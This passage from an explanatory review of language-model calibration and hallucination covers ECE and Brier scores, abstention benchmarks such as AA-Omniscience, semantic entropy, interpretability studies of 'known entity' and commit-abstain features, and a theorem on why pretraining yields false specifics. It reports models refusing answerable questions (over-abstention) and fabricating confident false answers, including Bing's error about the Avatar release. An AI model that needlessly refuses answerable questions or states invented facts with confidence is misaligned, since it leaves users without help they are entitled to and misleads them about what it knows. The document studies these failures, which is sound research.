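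Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, warn that a better Brier score does not by itself show better calibration. The score also depends on how well the confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. If the model relabelled its 90% answers as 60% and its 60% answers as 55%, the ECE would drop to zero, but the Brier score would drop only from 0.290 to 0.244. The remaining 0.244 reflects the nearly even mix of right and wrong answers in both groups, which relabelling can't change.

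A model can therefore be perfectly calibrated and useless. If it guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and gives each answer 50% confidence, its ECE is about zero. A model that gets 95 out of 100 questions right but claims to be certain every time is overconfident and has a worse ECE, 0.05, even though its answers are more useful. The Brier score ranks the two models correctly here, with 0.05 for the overconfident model and 0.25 for the one that guesses.

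Grading mistakes affect both measures. Terven and colleagues point out that automatic graders that look for an exact match can reject a valid answer because it is missing from the list of accepted ones. These rejections make a model look less accurate, and therefore more overconfident, than it is.

### Probabilities, numbers and phrases

Researchers can look for a model's confidence in three places, and what they find there need not agree.

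The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the set of probabilities it computes for the next token. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can take the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and rescale them so that they add up to 1. This is harder with free-form answers, because the model spreads its probability over many wordings of the same answer. A low probability for "Tolstoy" may only mean that the model was just as likely to write "Leo Tolstoy". Chatbot users don't normally see these probabilities, and outside researchers can't always get them.

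A researcher can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The model generates that percentage token by token, like the rest of its text, so the number may not match the probability it actually assigns to the answer.

Chatbots mostly express confidence to users in phrases such as "I think", "probably" or "very confident". To test whether these phrases are calibrated, a researcher first has to decide what probability each one stands for, and readers may well disagree about that. A flat statement also conveys confidence. DeepSeek gave its invented meaning of "PGGB" without a hedge, and it sounded as certain as a statement that Paris is in France.

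Stated percentages are the easiest of the three to test. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical entrance exams, and asked for a confidence figure with each answer. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and two small open models, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. All five were well behind the best models by 2026.

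| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 0.040 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 0.119 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 0.171 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 0.193 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 0.489 |

Four of the five models were overconfident, and GPT-5 was slightly underconfident. Mistral's stated confidence was near 100% on every answer, but only half its answers were right, so the figure was almost uninformative. Llama 3 and GPT-4o had the same stated confidence, although GPT-4o was more accurate.

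The researchers then added warnings to the questions. In the strongest one, they told the model that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis and that it should answer cautiously if uncertain. Average confidence fell only from 90.9% to 89.5% for GPT-4o, and the biggest drop, for GPT-4o-mini, was about four points. Tahermazandarani and colleagues treat this as a failure to account for uncertainty. That seems too harsh, because the questions had not changed and could still be answered. Accuracy stayed about the same under the warnings, so a calibrated model's confidence would have changed little. The models' overconfidence without the warnings is the more serious finding.

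### Abstention and its two failures

A model abstains when it declines to answer, for example by outputting "I don't know". It can err by fabricating an answer when it lacks the correct one, or by abstaining when it could have answered correctly, which is called over-abstention. Declining every question would prevent false answers but make the model useless.

The two failures pull against each other, so a single number rarely describes a model's behaviour well. Suppose two models face the same 100 questions:

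| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 40 |
| Wrong | 24 | 6 |
| Declined | 16 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | 24 of 40 = 60% | 6 of 60 = 10% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 60 of 84 = 71% | 40 of 46 = 87% |
| Correct minus wrong | 36 | 34 |

The hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model failed to get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Accuracy on attempted questions is the share of the model's answers that are correct, which indicates how far a user can trust an answer it gives. Terven and colleagues use the complement of this accuracy, the error rate among the answers given, together with coverage, the share of questions a model attempts. Here coverage is 84% for A and 46% for B.

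Model B looks far better on the hallucination rate and clearly better on attempted questions, but it gives 20 fewer correct answers. If B could have correctly answered every question A got right, it lost those 20 to over-abstention. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, A is slightly ahead, by 36 to 34. If it does twice as much harm, B leads by 28 to 12.

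The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, but it is easy to misread as the chance that an answer is wrong. A third model that got 90 questions right, got 6 wrong and declined 4 would have a hallucination rate of 60%, the same as A's. Yet it would make no more mistakes than B, and more than nine out of ten of its answers would be correct. Its rate is high because only ten questions count towards it, and the model answered six of them wrongly.

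Over-abstention is harder to measure than wrong answers, because an "I don't know" does not show whether the model would have been right. A tester has to ask again and insist on a best guess, and even then a correct guess may have been luck.

### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a factual quiz that scores abstentions separately from mistakes. The quiz comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers. The original version had 6,000 questions drawn from academic and industry sources. They covered 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering.

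On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it with version 1.1. The company removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already made public, rewrote ambiguous or wrong ones, and added new ones. Models' scores fell by an average of 2 points and a median of 0.6, so the two versions are roughly comparable. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's account of its methods. Models answer each question once, in their own words, without web search or other tools.

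Artificial Analysis' headline figure is a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. The company also reports accuracy (correct answers as a share of all questions) and the hallucination rate. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page with current results, defines that rate so that partial answers, like abstentions, count as neither right nor wrong.

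The table below gives results on version 1.1. The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The hallucination rate of GPT-6.2 Astra comes from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, published on 17 November 2026. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is 57% of the 21% it did not get right.

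| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 59% | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | about 57% | 79% | about 12% | about 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% | about 65% | about 17% | about 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | 58% | about 5% | about 93% |
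| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | about 48% | about 2% | about 96% |

Google's two models abstain far more readily than the others. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to 4%, while GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong answers to 59%. Users would see a smaller gap, though still a large one, because Astra answers more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis ranked Astra's accuracy second only to Fable 5.2's, which puts it somewhere between 65% and 79%. Astra therefore got between about 12% and 21% of all the questions wrong, compared with Argon's 2%.

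The same arithmetic changes the order of Anthropic's models. Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more of the questions correctly. It also has the highest net score of any model on the test. Fable is the best choice for someone who wants as many correct answers as possible and can check them. Anyone who will act on the answers unchecked has good reason to prefer one of the Gemini models, even though they refuse more often.

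Argon had a low hallucination rate but answered only about half of the questions, and the test can't show how many of the others it could have got right. The results for its successor, Carbon, give some hint. Per 100 questions, Carbon gave ten more correct answers than Argon and only two or three more wrong ones, even though its hallucination rate nearly tripled. Part of that gain could be new knowledge and part a greater tendency to answer.

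Effort settings complicate the comparison. They control how much reasoning a model does before it answers, and their names differ between companies. "High" was the top setting for Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), so Argon is not at a disadvantage when compared with Claude and GPT models at "max". Carbon's hallucination rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high, possibly because longer reasoning turns up a plausible answer where the model would otherwise have declined to give one. But Fable 5.2 showed no such rise between its high and max settings. Its accuracy went from 77% to 79%, and its share of wrong answers stayed at 12% or 13%.

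The hallucination rate shows how often a model failed to abstain when abstaining would have been better. Artificial Analysis describes it as a measure of a model's tendency to guess when it does not know the answer. That description is slightly too strong, because a model may instead be repeating something false that it learned from its training text, and the test counts both kinds of error in the same way.

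A very low hallucination rate is not impressive on its own. On the older version of the quiz, Artificial Analysis found that MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. On version 1.1, another tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, had the third-lowest, at 8%. Models of that size can store few specialised facts, so they presumably got these rates by declining most questions.

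The first results, in November 2025, already showed that models with similar knowledge could differ in their willingness to guess. Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high effort both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but Jackson and colleagues measured hallucination rates of 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5. GPT-5 therefore gave about ten more wrong answers per 100 questions. At launch, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

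By late 2026 the best models were well past that point, though mostly because they knew more. Developers have moved in different directions on guessing. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% on the first version of the test, and less than a year later Argon's was 4%. OpenAI's rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra in October to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, with both models run at max effort on the same version of the test. A leading model can evidently have a low rate, but the rate does not automatically fall as AI improves.

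### Questions with no correct answer to give

Every question on AA-Omniscience has an answer that some better-informed model could supply. Users also ask questions that nobody could answer as written, because they leave out a detail that the answer depends on or assume something false, as in a question about the year Einstein won his second Nobel Prize. Terven and colleagues note that AbstentionBench, a 2025 test, covers several such reasons for withholding an answer, including missing information and false premises. Knowing more facts helps with some of these questions, but for others a model has to notice that the question does not determine an answer.

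Tahermazandarani and colleagues made questions of roughly this kind from their medical ones by replacing the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", placed in a random position. They counted that choice as a correct abstention and any other choice as a hallucination.

| Model | Abstained | Average stated confidence | Wrong with confidence above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
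| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.6% | 97.0% | 82.8% |

No model abstained even four times in ten. (The paper's figures for Llama 3 are not fully consistent with one another, so its row is less reliable than the rest.)

The wording of the new option makes these results look worse than they are. If a question asks which vitamin prevents scurvy and vitamin C is removed from the list, a student who knows the answer has no true option to choose, since the question itself gives enough information. "None of the above" would have been a fairer option, and some of the models might have picked it more often. The experiment still shows that the models tended to choose a wrong medical answer when they could have abstained, and that most of them did so with high confidence.

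GPT-5 had the best calibration of the five models on the ordinary questions, but here it abstained about half as often as GPT-4o. Its average confidence fell from 80.9% to 69.1%, while GPT-4o's fell by less than five points. That drop was some sign that something was wrong, but GPT-5 still picked a wrong option four times out of five. A model can give fairly sensible confidence figures and not use them to decide when to abstain, which fits the high hallucination rate that Jackson and colleagues measured for GPT-5.

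Software around the model could act on its confidence levels instead. If a program had withheld every answer that GPT-5 gave at 80% confidence or less, it would have stopped more than three quarters of the wrong answers in this experiment. On the ordinary questions, though, the same rule would probably have withheld many correct answers as well, because GPT-5's average confidence there was only just above 80%.

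GPT-5's expected calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.60 when the correct options were removed. Part of that rise may come from how the error is calculated. The error is larger than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, 0.50, which is possible only if GPT-5 was underconfident on some answers. These were most likely abstentions. When a model chooses "insufficient information" with 20% confidence, the 20% may refer to the diagnosis, but the calculation treats it as confidence in the choice to abstain, which was correct.

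The experiment's stated percentages can also be compared with token probabilities for every model except GPT-5, whose probabilities OpenAI did not make available. For GPT-4o the two were close, at 86% stated and 88% from the probabilities. Mistral stated nearly 100%, but its token probabilities averaged 66%. Llama 3 stated 97%, but its token probabilities averaged 28%, barely above the 25% expected from a random pick among four options. If those probabilities are a fair guide to what Llama 3 had to go on, it was close to guessing despite its high stated confidence.

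## Whether a model can tell what it does not know

Llama 3's low token probabilities on the altered medical questions were a usable warning, although its answers showed no sign of it. If fabricated answers usually come with such a warning, the problem is that models don't use it properly, and better training could correct that. Without a warning, training can make a model decline more often, but can't teach it which questions to decline.

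At least one leading model must have a good signal of what it doesn't know. Gemini 4 Argon was right on about 96% of the AA-Omniscience questions it attempted. If it had declined the rest at random, it would also have scored about 96% by answering every question, and no model came close to that. The result doesn't show what Argon's signal is, or whether other models have one that they don't use.

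### Asking the model

The obvious way to test whether a model can tell what it does not know is to ask it. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did this at Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using models of up to 52 billion parameters, most of which had only been pretrained.

Researchers had a model answer a question, then showed it the answer and asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gave to "true". Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was close to 50% for most answers and not very useful. With 20 examples it was reasonably calibrated, and the answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall.

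The model also judged answers better when it was first shown several of its own attempts at the question. Asked for the third president of the United States, a model might produce James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington. It would then judge whether "James Monroe" was correct with all five answers in its prompt. This probably helped because disagreement among the attempts is a sign of ignorance.

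P(True) concerns a particular answer. Kadavath and colleagues also trained a model to predict, from the question alone, the probability that it would answer correctly. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". To set the training targets, they had the model answer each trivia question 30 times and used the fraction of answers that were correct. If 20 were correct, the target was two thirds. The model gave its prediction through an extra output.

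They evaluated the predictions by AUROC, as does most later work on this subject. Here AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model can answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one it can't. A useless signal has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. AUROC measures only how well a signal separates the two groups, so a model can do well on it and still be badly calibrated.

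| Task | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Supplying a missing word in a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The models' ability to predict whether they knew an answer carried over only partly to new tasks. Calibration carried over less well, and the models trained on trivia were mostly underconfident on other tasks. But P(IK) rose, as it should, when the researchers added a text containing the answer.

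Kadavath and colleagues point out that this evidence may only show that the model has learned how hard a question is in general, not whether it can answer that question itself. To check, they compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each predicted its own results somewhat better than the other's, but the effect was small. A sense of general difficulty still helps a model decide whether to answer, but it will fail where the model's knowledge is unusual, for example on an easy question about an event after its training cutoff.

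### Measuring the spread of the answers

A model that is guessing will often guess differently next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement that needs no examples of right and wrong answers. It works in three steps:

1. A program puts the same question to the model several times, usually ten, with the usual randomness in picking tokens.
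2. It groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer to a question about the capital of France. Another language model makes these comparisons.
3. It calculates how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

The measure of spread is entropy, which is zero when all the answers fall into one group and grows as they scatter. If $p_i$ is the share of the answers in group $i$, the semantic entropy is

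$$\mathrm{SE}=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i.$$

Suppose a chatbot answers the question about "PGGB" ten times. If it gives one meaning five times, another three times and a third twice, then

$$\mathrm{SE}=-(0.5\ln 0.5+0.3\ln 0.3+0.2\ln 0.2)\approx 1.03.$$

| How ten answers divide by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All ten agree | 0 |
| Nine agree, one differs | 0.33 |
| Five, three and two | 1.03 |
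| All ten differ | 2.30 |

A developer can choose a threshold and have the system withhold any answer whose entropy is above it. (This is the simpler version of the method, which counts answers. The full version weights them by the probabilities the model gave them, but the two performed about equally well.)

The method works because it groups answers by meaning. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on five sets of questions with six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.790. The same calculation on exact wordings, which counts every paraphrase as a disagreement, reached 0.691, and P(True) reached 0.698. In another test, they had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and checked 150 claims from the biographies. Semantic entropy picked out the false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each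 claim was likely to be true.

The program can also group answers wrongly. When Llama 2 dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the program put the two answers into different groups and raised a false alarm. In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Li and Du (2026) add that the result can depend on the order in which the program processes the answers. Their method instead lets an answer belong to several groups to different degrees.

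Farquhar and colleagues concluded that language models "just don't know they know what they don't know". In other words, a model's probabilities often contain evidence of its ignorance that its answers don't express. A user who asks once sees only one answer, which can sound just as sure as the conflicting answers the model might have given instead. The evidence appears only when a program asks the same question repeatedly and compares the answers.

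### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Researchers have to look at a model's internal computation to find out whether the model itself uses such evidence. A model processes text in layers, and after each layer its state at a given token is a long list of numbers. Researchers search these numbers for features, which are patterns that become active when the text involves a particular concept. They can then strengthen or suppress a feature and see whether the output changes.

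Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a user asks the model something, pushing it towards an apology. When the question concerns something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers. The model had no information about the name Michael Batkin, and it declined when asked which sport he plays.

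Anthropic tested this account by artificially activating the "known answer" features when the model was asked about Batkin. The model then replied, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess.

The same failure happens without interference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Some of the features for known entities were active, evidently because the model recognised his name, and they weakened the default refusal even though the model did not know his papers. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

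This is one of the clearest explanations of a fabrication so far, but it is incomplete. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The interventions also had to be very strong to have an effect, and activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan.

Similar features exist in other companies' models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found them in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Then they looked for features that were active almost only on known entities or almost only on unknown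 ones. The best features worked across all four categories. One of them was active on "Michael Joordan", on the film "20 Angry Men" and on the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", but not on the real names.

The researchers then asked the smallest model 100 questions about unknown entities. It declined to answer almost all of them when they strengthened the "unknown" feature, and far fewer than usual when they altered the model so that it could no longer represent this feature. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The push was again strong, about twice the size of the model's normal internal state.

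Ferrando and colleagues found these features with a tool trained on the pretrained model, yet the features also controlled refusals in the finished chatbot. This suggests that pretraining produced a signal for unfamiliar names and that post-training connected it to the phrase "I don't know", so developers may not need to create self-knowledge from scratch.

They also asked the model whether it was sure it knew an entity. It leaned towards "yes" even for entities it did not know, so a model's account of its own knowledge can be wrong while an internal feature is right. Strengthening the feature for known entities pushed it only slightly further towards "yes".

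### When a model answers despite the signal

Recognising a name is only one part of deciding whether to answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this decision in ten models from five developers, ranging from 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used three sets of questions, each mixing answerable and unanswerable ones. Some unanswerable questions had no definite answer, some came with a passage that did not contain the answer, and some were missing a document the model needed.

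Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score. Nguyen and colleagues compared the best score of any token that would begin an answer with the best score of any token that would begin an abstention:

$$\Delta=\text{best score for answering}-\text{best score for abstaining}.$$

If $\Delta$ is positive, the model leans towards answering. This predicted what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

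The margin was clearly lower for unanswerable questions. It separated them from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.811, so the models distinguished the two to some extent. Even so, $\Delta$ was zero or positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

The researchers attached a dial to every component of the model to find which ones were responsible. They tuned the dials to raise $\Delta$ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they applied pressure to turn every dial up, and separately to turn every dial down. Most dials moved under this pressure. The components whose dials did not, typically about 5%, make up what the researchers call the commit-abstain circuit. The components that favour answering tend to be in earlier layers. Those that favour abstaining are mostly near the end, where they often fail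 to overcome the preference for answering that has already built up.

Amplifying the two kinds of component by a factor of up to three had the expected effects:

| Components amplified | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Those that favour answering | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Those that favour abstaining | 41.5% | 19.7% |

When amplified tenfold or more, the components that favour answering almost eliminated needless refusals, but those that favour abstaining never came close to eliminating unsupported answers, even when amplified 1,000-fold.

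In another experiment, removing the components that favour answering flipped far more decisions towards answering than towards abstaining (31.7% against 3.4%). If those components only encouraged answering, removing them should have made the models more cautious. Nguyen and colleagues explain that they also carry much of the information that separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Consistent with this, removing them lowered the AUROC by 0.17, compared with about 0.07 for random components.

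They describe the problem as a failure of control rather than of knowledge. Their results support this only in part. They trained a small separate program to read the circuit and decide whether the model should answer. It made the right decision in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the model's own margin, so the models did contain information they were not using. But most of the gain came from fewer needless refusals, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. If the two kinds of question were equally common, as the figures suggest, the program still let through answers to about a quarter of the unanswerable ones. The problem therefore seems to lie partly in the signal, or at least in what anyone can yet read from it.

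As with difficulty, a model may be detecting a property of the question rather than a gap in its own knowledge, since the wording of a question about an unknowable future may show that it can't be answered. Still, the program improved decisions by an average of 6.9 percentage points on two sets of questions it had not seen.

On this task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of about 0.53 across the ten models, hardly better than chance. A model can give the same unsupported answer every time, for instance by always picking the most likely name when the passage doesn't determine the answer. Different kinds of ignorance show up in different ways, so a developer can't assume that one detector will find them all.

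### Falsehoods that a model holds firmly

All these methods detect uncertainty, so they can miss errors that a model makes confidently. If it learned a common misconception in pretraining, it may give the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, and its semantic entropy will be zero, just as for a correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not cover such errors.

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, show that a model's doubt is a useful but limited sign that its answer is wrong. They tested six small open models, three from Meta's Llama family and three from the Qwen family, and measured the average log-probability each model gave to the tokens of its own answer. This measure separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.86.

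They then trained each model to write "I'm not sure" on the questions where this figure was lowest and to keep its own answer on the rest. This method needed no labels showing which answers were correct. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of wrong answers among those it gave fell from 44.5% to 16.4%. Training with such labels lowered it to 14.9%, and the researchers could detect no real difference between the two methods on any of the six models. Both methods made the models decline many questions. After the label-free training, the Llama model answered only 38% of the questions, and one of the Qwen models only 8%.

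Asaria and colleagues report that the models answered 36% of all questions wrongly but too confidently for the signal to flag. That figure must come from a more lenient threshold than the one above, at which the Llama model gave wrong answers to only about 6% of all questions. A stricter threshold catches more of these confident errors but also rejects more correct answers, because the signal gives both similar scores.

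*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's internal signals mostly reflect whether it is recalling something it has learned, rather than whether its answer is true. For example, a model has often seen Barack Obama's name together with Chicago. Recalling that association can produce the right answer to a question about the city where Obama taught law, but it can also produce the false answer that he was born there.

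The researchers tested this on about 12,300 factual questions with Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. A large change meant the answer depended on associations with the name, and a small one meant the model was more or less guessing, as when it said an obscure person was born in Portland.

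| Llama 3 8B | Wrong answers based on an association | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| AUROC for telling them from correct answers | 0.48 to 0.69 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Declined after training to refuse them | 33% | 82% |

Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers sorted the answers, since they put a wrong answer in the first group if it depended on the name as strongly as correct answers do. But the two groups also differed in ways the sorting did not guarantee, such as how strongly the model represented the name internally. The last row shows that training worked well where the model had a signal to learn from, and much less well where it did not.

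Errors based on associations made up only 16% of wrong answers. They accounted for about 29% of errors on well-known subjects and about 1% on the least-known. A user who asks mostly about famous people and places will therefore see a larger share of the errors that are hardest to detect. All these figures come from small models, and larger ones could do better.

A model can give a wrong answer with high confidence even when it is able to produce the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) chose questions that a model consistently answered correctly, but it got some of them wrong when they put harmless text in front, such as a child's request for help with a school project. Between 10% and 40% of these errors came with more confidence than the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Many of the same confident errors recurred with a different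 introduction, though that one was less harmless because it told the model that guessing was better than not answering. Asking again in plain words would expose an error of this kind, but not a misconception that the model repeats however a person asks.

Bing's first false statement to Curious_Evolver was that the new *Avatar* film was not out yet. This matched what the model had learned before its cutoff, so the model might well have repeated it with high confidence on every attempt, and its internal signals may have given no warning of the error. The evidence that the statement was wrong was the date, which Bing gave correctly one message later.

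## Why training on text produces false specifics

On 11 May 2025, the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and three colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) also reports that three chatbots asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation gave three different titles with three different years, all wrong.

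Scattered answers like these suggest that the model was guessing. Kalai and colleagues give a statistical explanation for why a program trained on text would guess at a date when it hardly ever misspells a word. They published a revised version in Nature in April 2026, in the paper that contains the "PGGB" question. They argue that pretraining produces false specifics, and that the way tests are scored helps these errors persist through later training.

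### Predicting a sentence and making one up

The explanation goes back to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which pointed out that the same model can both predict text and produce it. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, because many people who type "tuna" want "sandwich" next. But suppose a program uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences, such as one saying that a certain woman ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Nearly all of those sentences will be false, because there are far more lunches people could have eaten than lunches they did eat. Pretraining rewards good prediction, and a good predictor has to give some probability to many lunches that never happened.

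A language model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from patterns because birthdays are essentially random. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the research, illustrates the difference with photographs of pets. Given enough labelled photos, a program learns to tell cats from dogs, but however many it sees, it won't learn to read a pet's birthday from its picture.

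### From writing statements to judging them

To turn this into a theorem, Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. For the judging task, they draw half the statements from the same source as the training text, which they assume is free of errors, and pick the other half at random from plausible falsehoods.

Any language model can act as the judge, because it gives every statement a probability. It marks a statement valid if that probability is above $1/|\mathcal E|$, where $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of plausible falsehoods. Theorem 1 of the paper then connects the two tasks:

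$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta .$$

- $\mathrm{err}$ is the model's error rate, the probability that a statement it produces is false.
- $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the misclassification rate, the share of the pile that the model marks wrongly. (The letters stand for "is it valid".)
- $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones. For birthdays it is about 1/364, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
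- $\delta$ is the calibration term. Take all the statements to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. The model produces statements from this group with a certain frequency, and the source of the training text contains them with a certain frequency. $\delta$ is the difference between the two.

If the last two terms are small, the model's rate of false output is at least about twice its misclassification rate.

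An invented world of 1,000 people illustrates the terms. The source mentions each person's birthday equally often and never includes "I don't know". The training text happens to include 800 of the birthdays.

| Model | Twice the misclassification rate | δ | Lower bound | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the 800 at their natural frequency, guesses the rest | 20% | 0 | 19.7% | 19.9% |
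| Repeats only the 800 | 20% | 20% | none | 0 |
| Always says "I don't know" | 100% | 100% | none | 0 |

The first model gives each known birthday a probability of 1/1,000 and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over every possible date for the other 200 people. When used to judge statements, it accepts the 800 known birthdays and rejects everything else, including 200 true statements. Those 200 are a tenth of all the statements judged. Doubling that fraction and subtracting 1/364 gives 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is slightly higher, at 19.9%, because 20% of its answers are guesses and only one guess in 365 is right.

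The other two models never produce a falsehood, which is consistent with the theorem because their δ is large. The second model outputs a known birthday every time, but known birthdays make up only 80% of the source.

The proof splits all statements at the threshold.

1. Above the threshold, the judge's mistakes are the falsehoods it accepts. Each one makes up $1/(2|\mathcal E|)$ of the pile, but the model produces it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$. So the model's false output here is at least twice the judge's mistakes.
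2. Below the threshold, the mistakes are the true statements that the judge rejects. Half the pile comes from the source, so doubling these mistakes gives the share of the source that lies below the threshold.
3. The model puts nearly the same share of its own output there. By the definition of δ, it can fall short by at most δ.
4. Hardly any of that output can be true. There are at most $|\mathcal V|$ true statements below the threshold, each with a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal E|$, so together they account for at most $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$. The rest is false.

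Adding the two sides gives the theorem. It holds regardless of whether the model produces one word at a time or how its developers designed it.

The newsletter writer russabbott, in a post on *Why language models hallucinate*, objects that OpenAI's account confuses generating fluent language with generating valid statements. Pretraining does aim only at likely text, but the theorem assumes a source that contains only true statements, so a model that imitated the source perfectly would never make an error. The model still makes errors because it has seen only part of the source.

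### Why pretraining keeps the calibration term small

The bound is useful only if δ is small. δ compares the model's output with the source of its training text at a single threshold, which is a weaker test than the usual calibration, where confidence is compared with accuracy. Even a model that gives every string the same probability has a δ of zero.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If a model produces the statements above the threshold too rarely, multiplying all their probabilities by a number slightly above 1, and reducing the others to compensate, would lower the average prediction penalty. The penalty initially changes at a rate equal in size to δ, so if training has already made all such improvements, δ must be close to zero. The model that repeats only 800 birthdays fails badly by this standard because it gives the other 200 a probability of zero,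 which makes its penalty infinite when one of them appears.

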